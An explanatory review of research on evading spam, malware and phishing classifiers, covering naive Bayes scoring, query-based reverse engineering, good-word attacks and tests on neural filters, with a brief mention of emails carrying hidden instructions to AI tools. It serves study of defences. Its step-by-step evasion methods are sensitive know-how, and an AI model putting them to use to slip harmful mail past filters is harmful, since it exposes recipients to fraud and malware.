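# Automated attacks on spam filters and other security classifiers: what the research shows

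## How a filter decides and how an attacker can test it

A spam filter separates unwanted email from the mail a person wants to read. Malware detectors do something similar for files, and phishing detectors for messages and web pages that imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. All of these programs are classifiers, meaning they sort inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. Most now rely on machine learning. Their makers collect many labeled examples, and an algorithm finds which properties go with which label.

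A classifier can let a harmful input through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Attackers mostly want false negatives, and they can look for them by sending something, seeing whether it gets through, changing it and trying again. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, traces the academic study of such attacks to papers on spam filtering from 2004, ten years before the better-known finding that slight changes to a picture can fool image-recognition networks. The newer worry is that software, and lately AI, can carry out this trial and error much faster than a person and for longer.

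### From rules to word statistics

Early spam filters followed rules written by hand. SpamAssassin, a free filter from that period, checked each message against hundreds of rules and added points to a spam score for every match. In a history of the spam arms race that 150sec republished, Gautham Koorma writes that spammers got around such rules within days by misspelling words and switching to new server addresses.

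The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this sort. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a check for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and every tightening of the rules blocked more legitimate mail, so he switched to counting words. He split about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones into words and word-like strings, including those in the headers (the technical lines that record where a message came from), and counted how often each occurred in the two collections. From the counts, his program calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For each new message, the program picked the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from a neutral 0.5, combined those probabilities into one for the whole message, and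 treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9.

In machine learning, the presence of each word is called a feature, a measured property of the input, and 0.9 is the threshold, the score above which the filter treats a message as harmful. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as getting a spam in the inbox, so he counted every occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice to make the filter less likely to block such mail. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though he had both trained and tested it on his own mail.

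Graham was not the first to build such a filter. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he acknowledged two papers from 1998, one of which described a filter that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. He attributed its weaker results partly to a small training set (160 spams and 466 other messages) and partly to its ignoring the headers. He later told USENIX, an association for computing professionals, that he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. That ease probably mattered a good deal, because other programmers adopted the variant quickly. SpamAssassin added word statistics to its rules, and *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019), a survey, lists it with SpamBayes and Bogofilter among the filters based on the same method, naive Bayes.

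### A worked example

Naive Bayes is easiest to follow in odds. For each word the filter holds a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. To judge a message, it starts from the odds of spam before anyone has read a word and multiplies by the ratio for each word it finds:

odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

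The method is called "naive" because multiplying the ratios assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. They don't, but the filters still work fairly well. Graham also assumed even prior odds because the share of spam in his mail varied so much from hour to hour that he saw no use in estimating it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "refund" occurs in 4% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 20, and that "urgent" occurs in 5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 5. A message contains both words and no others that affect the odds. If the prior odds are even, the odds that the message is spam are 1 × 20 × 5, or 100 to 1. That is a probability of 100/101, about 0.99, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks the message.

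A probability of 0.9 equals odds of 9 to 1, so the sender has to cut the odds by a factor of just over 11. Dropping "urgent" leaves odds of 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95, so the filter still blocks the message. Dropping "refund" leaves odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and the message passes. Adding a word that is twenty times more common in legitimate mail than in spam has the same effect as dropping "refund".

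Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The two words contribute about 3.0 and 1.6, for a total of 4.6, which is above the threshold of about 2.2. A filter that works this way is a linear classifier: it adds up a fixed weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Each word has the same weight whatever else the message contains, so anything a sender learns about a word from one message holds for the next.

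Lowering the threshold would catch more spam but also block more legitimate mail. In the month to 10 January 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spams and his improved filter missed four, one of which had scored 0.88. It also blocked three messages he counted as legitimate, including one from someone in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals. He did not think the exact threshold mattered much, because few messages scored near the middle. SpamBayes has two thresholds and labels whatever falls between them "unsure" (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010, *The security of machine learning*).

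### Malware, phishing pages and modern mail systems

Malware and phishing detectors work the same way but use other features. A malware detector may use the text strings inside a file or the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A phishing detector may use a page's web address and details of the server that hosts it. Many of these detectors use neural networks, which can pick up combinations of features that naive Bayes ignores, but they still output a score or a verdict.

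Classifiers differ more in how freely an attacker can change the input. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that altered malware still has to work. Replacing one operating-system request with another may change what the program does or make it crash. Spammers have a milder version of the same problem. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best, and argued that a filter that forces spammers to tone down their sales pitch will drive some of them out of business even if their messages get through. The attacker's loss from changing the input is called the adversarial cost.

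Large mail systems consider more than a message's wording. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require bulk senders to Gmail to set up three forms of authentication: SPF, a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain; DKIM, a signature showing that the domain's owner sent the message; and DMARC, an instruction to receiving servers on how to handle messages that fail those checks. Google also tracks the reputation of each domain and server address, and tells senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%. A separate service, Safe Browsing, checks links.

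Large language models (LLMs), which can read and write text, are now among these checks. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that an LLM Google trained on spam, phishing and malware blocks 20% more spam than before, and that another model weighs hundreds of signals once a message looks risky. Chitrakar (2024), in *Redefining email security with LLMs*, describes a Microsoft model that judges what the sender wants the recipient to do, which helps with frauds that contain no link or attachment. The newest category of harmful mail targets AI systems. Microsoft's 2026 notice *Prompt injection protection for email* announces that the company's filter will treat messages carrying hidden instructions to AI tools as phishing.

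These companies publish high success rates that outsiders have little means of checking. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At those rates, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still get through. The figures are also a reason for caution about experiments on filters that read only text, since rewording a message doesn't fix a bad domain reputation or remove a dangerous link.

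### What an attacker can observe

A query, or probe, is a test input sent to see how a classifier responds. It is useful only if the attacker can find out what happened to it.

An attacker can test a filter most easily with a copy of it. Graham noted in 2003 that the company Assurance Systems would already run a customer's mail through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would catch it. Partly for this reason, he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. Spammers would then have to send a test mailing for each small change instead of trying it on a desktop copy, which would make their cycle of improvement "appallingly slow".

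An attacker without a copy of the filter can open an account with the same provider, send messages to it and see whether they land in the inbox or the junk folder. This shows how the filter treats mail to the attacker's own account, but the more the provider adapts its filtering to individual users, the less the result applies to other accounts. Rejected mail may also come back with an explanation. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail returns a code and a reason when it rejects a message for breaking the sender rules, but the codes it lists concern authentication and server set-up, so they offer little help to an attacker testing different wording. Spammers have also embedded remote images in their messages. When a recipient's mail program fetches the image, the sender knows that somebody opened the message.

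Some systems write more than a verdict into the mail they deliver. Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* lists the header fields that record each message's threat category, authentication results and spam confidence level. The recipient, who may be the attacker, can read these fields. The confidence level may be less informative than it looks, because it no longer decides what happens to a message in cloud organisations, according to Chenard's *What is the spam confidence level (SCL) in Microsoft 365?*, a guide from the email company Palisade.

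Someone making small changes to a message learns more from a score than from a verdict. In the worked example, dropping "urgent" lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.95. A sender who can see the score knows that the change helped, while one who can see only the verdict knows just that the message is still blocked. Rosenberg and colleagues use "black-box" only for attacks that rely on verdicts alone, but Biggio and Roli also apply it to attacks that use scores. This report follows the broader usage, in which a black-box attacker sees only a classifier's outputs, whether verdicts or scores, and a white-box attacker also knows its inner workings. Biggio and Roli stress that even a black-box attacker starts with some knowledge, because anyone attacking a spam filter knows what it is for and roughly what it must measure.

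An attacker can also use the filter's answers to train a substitute model, which imitates the filter and runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can query the substitute as often as they like without the defender seeing. However, the real filter may still block a message that passes the substitute.

An attacker who queries the real filter faces sending limits and may be noticed. Google limits how much mail a domain or server address may deliver in a given time, and warns that even test phishing messages can damage a domain's reputation and put it on blocklists. A query that the classifier labels harmful may also alert the defender. But probes arrive by the same route as everyone else's mail, so Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) argue in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* that encryption and other traditional security measures do little to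 stop them. Barreno and colleagues similarly hold that mail systems can reduce the feedback attackers receive by suppressing bounces and remote images, and in some settings can even send false signals, but cannot block all of it. A defender can also store past queries and look for series that resemble probing, a method called stateful detection.

### Kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems along three lines, and much of the later literature builds on their scheme.

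- **Exploratory or causative.** An exploratory attack leaves the filter as it is and looks for its mistakes, as when a spammer rewords an advertisement until it passes. A causative attack changes what the filter learns. A spammer might send innocent messages built from the words of a planned advertisement, in the hope that the filter will train on them and come to treat those words as harmless.
- **Integrity or availability.** An integrity attack gets harmful mail in, such as an advertisement that reaches the inbox. An availability attack keeps good mail out: a dishonest trader might try to make a competitor's filter throw away customers' orders.
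- **Targeted or indiscriminate.** A spammer with one particular advertisement to deliver is making a targeted attack. One who has many campaigns on hand and will send whichever gets through is making an indiscriminate attack.

The three choices are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues observe that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be exploratory attacks on integrity. They found causative attacks more interesting and potentially more harmful. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had provided some support for this view in 2008, when they showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

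Biggio and Roli match the exploratory and causative classes to the terms now in common use, evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing a harmful input so that an unchanged classifier passes it, and poisoning means corrupting the data or user feedback from which a classifier learns. The match is a little loose because some exploratory attacks don't evade a filter. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer puts a victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. Probing is also exploratory, but exploratory attacks don't require it. An attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may not need to send any queries to find a message that passes.

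### The argument in three premises

The claim that automated probing lets attackers manipulate these defences comes down to an argument of this form:

- **Premise 1:** Filters make errors that an attacker can use cheaply.
- **Premise 2:** Repeated queries find those errors.
- **Premise 3:** Automation makes querying faster and more persistent.
- **Conclusion:** Attackers can therefore manipulate the defence.

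*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes close to making this argument. It suggests that attackers may be able to find flaws by probing repeatedly, because they can be in continuous contact with a cyber defence, whereas an autonomous weapon might meet its enemy only occasionally. It also raises two of the main objections, that probing may alert the defender and that beating a model in an experiment is very different from beating a competent opponent.

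Almost nobody disputes that filters make errors, so the main question about premise 1 is whether "cheaply" is accurate. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments in which researchers alter harmful messages or files and count how many get past the filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), for instance, cites work in which swapping in synonyms, inserting words and spacing out suspicious words each made a filter misclassify messages. A high pass rate isn't enough to support the premise, because an altered message must also still persuade its reader and altered malware must still run.

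Premise 2 is partly a mathematical question. For some kinds of classifier, researchers can calculate how many queries an attacker needs in the worst case, and experiments can measure how many an attack used in practice. Both results are most informative when the filter stays the same during the attack. Graham was optimistic about statistical filters because they adapt. Once spammers start to misspell a word, the misspelling itself becomes strong evidence of spam.

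Premise 3 conflates automation with machine learning. A simple script can send out hundreds of variants without machine learning, and Biggio and Roli describe tools that had already made large-scale attacks practical for people without much skill. Machine learning would help attackers choose what to try next. SecurityWeek's report on a conference talk noted that malware authors had long tested their products against services that run antivirus programs, and predicted that they would use machine learning to search for blind spots. CSET's *Automating Cyber Attacks*, from November 2020, also expected machine learning to help with evasion, but expected attackers to adopt it less than many people supposed. That forecast predates ChatGPT by two years and should not count for much now. The relevant evidence is data on what a query costs, how many queries a program can make in an hour, and how many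 of them the defender flags.

The conclusion follows only if the premises all hold for the same filter. That filter must have an error that takes little effort to exploit, and the attacker must find it before they run out of queries, the defender notices them or the filter is retrained. Defenders also use automation. Wen says that Gmail's LLM reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before, and each report is a chance to correct an error that an attacker has just found. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. For filters, the most direct evidence comes from researchers' tests of commercial products, where the defender can respond, and from records of real attacks.

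## Theory: how many queries it takes to find a message that passes

The first mathematical work on evasion assumed an attacker who already knows the filter and so needs no queries. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between two players who know everything about each other. The attacker knows the weight of every word and the threshold, and the defender knows how much the attacker loses by each change to a message and gains from a delivered spam.

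### An attacker who knows the filter

A blocked spam message scores above the threshold by some amount, measured in log-odds as in the earlier worked example. Each possible change lowers the score by a known amount at a known cost. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and leaves the message alone if even that set costs more than delivery is worth. Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but in practice rounding the log-odds to whole units makes the problem quick to solve. If the attacker can only add words, and every word costs the same, the attacker simply adds the words most typical of legitimate mail first.

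The defender then adjusts the filter to work out which spams the attacker would have disguised as each incoming message. The filter includes those spams' probabilities when it estimates how likely the message is to be spam. A message therefore becomes suspicious if it has only just enough innocent words to pass.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It did worse when the attacker used synonyms, missing 164 of the reworded spams, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

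The adjusted filter had a large advantage in these tests because it was given the attacker's exact budget and method, and the attacker did not anticipate the adjustment. When the researchers let the attacker add words and the filter adjust in repeated turns, the two never reached a stable state. Words that the attacker added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the attacker dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) noted that few other methods for making classifiers robust to evasion can handle yes/no features, such as whether a word is present.

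### Replacing knowledge with queries

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can send any input and see the verdict. They call this a membership query because the verdict shows whether the input belongs to the harmful class. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes.

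The attacker also has an ideal message in mind, the one that makes the best sales pitch. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse some other message x is:

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, yᵢ is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name, for instance, would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest a(x) among all inputs that the filter passes.

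Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds an input with the minimal cost in a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries then grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. Exponential growth would soon make a search impractical. For n = 100 features, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A family is "ACRE k-learnable" if a method can guarantee a cost within k times the minimum in a polynomial number of queries.

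Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Lowd and Meek describe one with yes/no features that passes only two of all possible inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing.

Linear classifiers are much easier to search, because their weights are fixed. Suppose first that features can take any numerical value. The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match a message that passed. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature that flipped it must carry weight. This takes at most n queries, one per feature. The attacker then repeatedly halves the change to that feature to find a message that only just passes, and moves the feature one unit further in the passing direction.

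From that point the attacker measures the weight of each of the other features with a line search, changing that feature alone until the verdict flips. The further it has to move, the smaller its weight. A feature that flips the verdict after four units has a quarter of the weight of the first one. If it also costs a tenth as much to change, it has 2.5 times as much weight per unit of cost. The lowest-cost evasion starts from the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimal cost as the attacker likes in polynomially many queries.

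### When a word is either there or not

Line search doesn't work on the yes/no features that many spam filters use, such as whether a word appears, because they have no intermediate values to search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether such a feature matters is NP-complete. A feature matters if there is any message in which changing it alone flips the verdict. A word with a tiny weight affects the verdict only when the other words add up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a combination is equivalent to the subset-sum problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total, for which no fast general method is known.

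Lowd and Meek's second method doesn't require this knowledge, but it assumes that every added or removed word is equally undesirable to the attacker. It starts from the legitimate message, which it treats as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam. It undoes the alterations one by one, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, and then looks for any two remaining alterations that it can replace with a single new one. It repeats these steps until neither reduces the number of alterations.

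In the earlier worked example, the blocked message scored 4.6 against a threshold of about 2.2, so its score had to fall by about 2.4. Suppose the attacker gets it through by adding two words that each lower the score by 1.5. Removing either word would get the message blocked again, but one word that lowers the score by 3 can replace both.

The final message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If another passing message had fewer than half as many, its most helpful change would be worth more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, and the method would already have replaced those two with it. In tests on filters trained on Hotmail messages, the number of changes was never more than 1.5 times the minimum, though the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list. The proof applies only when all word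 changes count equally, which limits its use because a spammer can't treat the product's name like any other word. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012), in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, later extended the problem to linear classifiers that sort inputs into more than two classes.

### Evasion without a copy of the filter

The line-search method estimates every weight, so the attacker ends up with a copy of the filter. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a filter without estimating its weights, and that the same kind of search works against a larger family of classifiers.

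A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex region. For linear classifiers, both do. An anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, and blocks the rest, has a convex passed region. Finding one input that passes and is close to what the attacker wants to send often takes far fewer queries than reconstructing the boundary of the convex region, which can take exponentially many.

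When the blocked region is convex and costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's formula, the inputs within some cost C of the ideal message form a many-dimensional diamond. The diamond has two corners for each feature, which the attacker reaches by raising or lowering that feature alone. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, it also blocks everything in between, because the blocked region is convex, so no message within cost C can pass. If the filter passes one corner, the attacker has found a message that passes at cost C. Either result narrows the possible range of the minimal cost.

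The number of steps this takes, rounded up, is:

L = log₂( log₂(highest possible cost ÷ lowest possible cost) ÷ log₂(1 + tolerance) )

Suppose the minimal cost lies between 1 and 1,024 and the attacker will accept a message whose cost is up to 10% above the minimum. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10 and that of 1.1 is about 0.1375. Dividing the first by the second gives about 72.7, whose base-2 logarithm is about 6.2, so the search takes seven steps. The first step tests a cost of 32 and narrows the range to either 1 to 32 or 32 to 1,024. Either way, the top of the range is 32 times the bottom. Each later step takes the square root of that ratio, giving about 5.7, 2.4, 1.5, 1.24, 1.11 and finally 1.06, which is within the tolerance.

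But each step can take two queries per feature, so with 1,000 features the seven steps may need 14,000 queries. For linear classifiers, half as many are enough, because the attacker starts with a message that passed, and it shows in which direction to change each feature.

Nelson and colleagues also give a faster variant, which follows one feature for several steps before checking the others. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to L + √L × D instead of L × D, where L is the number of steps and D is the number of features. The variant saves queries only in long searches. For seven steps and 1,000 features, they prove an upper limit of 14,007 queries, while L × D is only 7,000. They also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features.

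If the passed region is the convex one, checking the diamond's corners is not enough, because the diamond may touch the region on a face. Nelson and colleagues instead sample points inside the region by a random walk, cut the region through its middle, discard the part that can't contain messages needing less change, and repeat. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵ queries, so polynomial growth is little evidence that a spammer could carry out the attack.

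### Where the number of queries explodes

These results depend on how the total change to a message is measured. If the total is the sum of the sizes of the separate changes, the messages within a given total form a diamond, and the attacker has to check only its corners, two per feature. If the total is instead the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), many small changes count for less than one large change with the same sum, and the messages within a given total form a ball. To rule out a passing message with a smaller total, the attacker then has to check directions all over the ball's surface, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of features.

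For this kind of cost and a convex blocked region, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs, in the worst case, at least this many queries, where ε is the tolerance:

( (1 + ε)² ÷ ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, this is about 2 × 10³⁷. If the attacker will accept twice the minimal cost, it falls to about 1.3 million. Similar exponential limits hold for other cost functions that favour many small changes over a few large ones, at least when the tolerance is tight.

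These figures are little comfort to defenders because they describe the classifiers in the family that are hardest to evade. A linear filter stays easy to evade, because an attacker who has measured its weights can work out the best change under any reasonable cost function without further queries. The limits also apply only to an attacker who wants a guarantee of being close to the minimum cost. A spammer needs a message that passes the filter and still sells, and may find one long before proving that no lower-cost message exists.

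### Must there be errors to find?

Counting queries is useful only if the attacker can evade the filter with small changes to the original message. Several theorems from 2018 suggest that such changes must exist when a classifier uses very many features. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any region that isn't very small. If a classifier's errors fill such a region, a small change to almost any input will produce one that it misclassifies.

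*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) covers inputs made of n yes/no features, with every combination equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, changing a number of features proportional to √n is enough to turn half of all inputs into errors. For very large n, that number is at most 1.17√n. With 10,000 features, it would be about 117, or just over 1% of them. But for most emails, adding or removing 117 words would amount to a rewrite, and Dalvi and colleagues allowed their attacker only 20.

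*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to features that are independent but not equally likely, which is close to what naive Bayes assumes about words. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) adds that an attacker can find the necessary changes in polynomial time when the features are independent.

Even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable, according to Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. One of their theorems concerns changes to a few pixels of an image. For a random image of a given class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or would change its label after changes to at most k of its n pixels is at least:

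1 − 2U × e^(−k²/n)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the space of possible images. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly and rises as they become more alike. For 10,000 pixels, 300 changes and U = 1, the probability is at least 99.98%. If U is 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

The theorem also requires that the class's label cover no more than half of the space, and in a filter with two labels, normally only one does. If the filter treats most strange inputs as harmful, the guarantee applies to small changes that get legitimate messages blocked, but the attacker wants changes that get harmful messages through.

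The main objection is that real data are not spread out in this way. Shafahi and colleagues made part of this objection themselves, pointing out that enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by repeating each pixel raises the number of dimensions without making the digits any easier to attack in principle. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small part of the space.

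Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found such concentration in photographs of seeds and food and in AI-generated pictures. When they put their measurements into one of Shafahi's formulas, the guaranteed probability fell below zero, so the formula guaranteed nothing. Robustness requires concentration in a small volume, but the classes must also lie far enough apart. In the same study, attacks on 192 trained networks generally needed smaller changes as image resolution rose, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the geometry, the data or the design of the networks. An earlier study of real datasets, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable, and that the theorems are no reason to give up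 on building more robust ones.

All these measurements are on images. Email and software probably fit the theorems' assumptions even less well, because words in a message depend heavily on one another and almost no random combination of words or instructions is a readable email or a working program. The theorems are therefore weak support for the claim that filters make errors an attacker can exploit with little effort, and experiments on real messages and files are better evidence. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. They add that a classifier could avoid the guaranteed errors by labelling unfamiliar inputs "don't know". SpamBayes does something similar with its "unsure" label, although an attacker could still push legitimate mail into that category.

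### The assumptions behind the query counts

The query methods assume that the filter stays the same throughout the attack. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowing how to defeat a classifier today would be of any use tomorrow. A search that takes 14,000 queries may outlast several rounds of retraining, and what an attacker learned from the old filter may be wrong for the new one. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists ten open problems, including the case of a filter that retrains on the attacker's own queries. If the filter treats every query as harmful, it may stop the evasion but also begin to block legitimate mail that resembles the queries, which is itself a kind of attack.

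A defender can also keep several filters and pick one at random for each message, so that the same query may get different answers. How much this helps was another of the ten problems. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, answered it for an attacker who trains a copy on the filter's verdicts. With two filters, the best copy's error rate is the share of mail on which they disagree, multiplied by the probability of picking the less likely filter. If they disagree on 6% of messages and the defender uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong 3% of the time. Two accurate filters can't disagree often, so the protection shrinks as the filters improve. Tests on Enron email showed this effect. In their models, the defender should usually choose evenly between the filters when attacks are targeted and always use the better filter when attacks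 are indiscriminate.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* also points out that standard attack algorithms may fail to find changes that would beat a random mixture of linear classifiers, so tests that rely on them can make the mixture look safer than it is. Perdomo and Singer (2019) modelled a contest over several classifiers as a game in which the attacker needs to randomise too.

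Vorobeychik and Li also studied which classifiers other than convex-inducing ones are easy to attack. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn to imitate it. The imitation is accurate only on average, over the kind of mail in the examples, so the copy and the original may differ on a message built to sit just inside the threshold.

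The attacker must also know which features the filter uses, but does not seem to need all of them. Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features, and their attackers tried at most 23,000 dictionary words. Against naive Bayes, the median evading message needed 23 changed words with the whole dictionary and 34 with a list of 1,000 common words. But in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes, and 27.6% of those against the other filter, the attacker found no word in the body that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve this, but it might not work against a filter that relies heavily on the sender's reputation.

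In these models, an attacker can send any polynomial number of queries without penalty. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of queries take resources and arouse suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening more accounts or slowing down. Their own search would be conspicuous, since every query is the intended spam with one feature changed. They ignored this on purpose to find the worst case a filter could face. The models also leave out the extra risk of sending a query that the filter blocks.

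These models assume that the attacker sees only the filter's verdicts, so they understate the danger when the filter also reveals its scores. If the filter is linear, the attacker can then calculate all its weights with one more query than there are features. For 1,000 features, that is 1,001 queries, compared with up to 7,000 in the verdict-only example above.

Finally, the methods choose a list of feature values and assume that the attacker can produce an input to match. This is fairly easy for a filter that only checks which words are present, though the result may not read well. Other lists of values correspond to no possible email or working program. If the attacker can't change a feature at all, the method of Nelson and colleagues leaves it out of the search, and the best remaining message may be much worse for the attacker. Their 2010 list of problems also includes how to search with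 real emails and files, when the attacker can only approximate the desired query, and whether a sample of the filter's training data would let an attacker do much of the search offline.

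## Experiments on email filters, from added words to rewriting by language models

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words before anyone had measured how well this worked. Researchers call this a good-word attack because the filter associates the added words with legitimate mail. In the earlier example, "refund" and "urgent" gave a message odds of 100 to 1 of being spam. Suppose the sender keeps the original text and adds a word that is ten times more common in legitimate mail than in spam, a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The odds fall to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 still blocks the message. A second such word lowers the odds to 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, a probability of 0.5, and the message passes.

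### Finding the good words

The sender still has to find out which words will help a spam get past the filter. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described a way to do this in a 2004 talk, *How to Beat an Adaptive Spam Filter*. He sent one blocked spam to a learning filter 10,000 times, adding different random words each time. He then trained a second filter to distinguish the copies that got through from those that were blocked. This identified words he could add to get the spam past the first filter. The method works only if the sender can find out whether each copy got through, and the words may be useless against a filter trained on someone else's mail.

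Lowd and Meek ran a larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on Hotmail messages. Both are linear classifiers, but the maximum entropy filter sets all its weights together instead of word by word. An attacker who guessed at words typical of legitimate mail, without querying the filter, could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, while an attacker who could query the filter needed only 30.

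To test a candidate word, the attacker adds it to a message that the filter only just blocks. If the message now passes, the word is a good one. This takes about one query per candidate, and the attacker can reuse the good words in every later message until the filter changes.

Lowd and Meek found that retraining the filter, the obvious defence, weakened the attack. Suppose a good word occurs in 5% of legitimate mail and 0.5% of spam. If spammers use it until it also occurs in 5% of spam, the next retraining gives it a ratio of 1, and it no longer helps spam get through. The attacker then has to look for new words, much as in the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated.

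Another defence is to stop good words in one part of a message from cancelling bad words in another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* describes two studies, from 2007 and 2008, in which Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge split each email into segments and judged the segments as a group. In the worked example, a segment containing "refund" and "urgent" would still have odds of 100 to 1 however many innocent words followed it. These filters withstood good words better than naive Bayes and other standard classifiers. A spammer could presumably respond by mixing the good words into the sales pitch, though this would make it somewhat harder to read.

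### Attacks on neural networks

Neural networks might be harder to fool than naive Bayes, because they can consider how words combine. *A Comprehensive Analysis* tested six of them on three public collections (SpamAssassin, Enron-Spam and TREC 2007) with about 118,000 messages in total. The researchers trained five from scratch. The sixth, DistilBERT, is a small language model already trained on general text, which they adapted to spam.

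The attacker in these tests could see a filter's scores. The researchers had one of the six networks score each word separately and used the scores to choose 3% of the words in the collection. They then altered those words in the messages they gave to all six networks. The table shows accuracy, the share of messages that a network labelled correctly, on about 6,700 test messages from Enron-Spam. The last row comes from a separate test on 1,000 messages written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam.

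| Change to the messages | Accuracy of the worst network | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Chosen words replaced by an unknown word | 55.4% | 88.8% |
| Chosen words deleted | 65.4% | 85.7% |
| Letters inserted in chosen words | 63.7% | 85.4% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in chosen words | 72.7% | 90.1% |
| Chosen words replaced by synonyms | 93.8% | 97.4% |
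| New messages written by GPT-3.5 | 32.2% | 71.0% |

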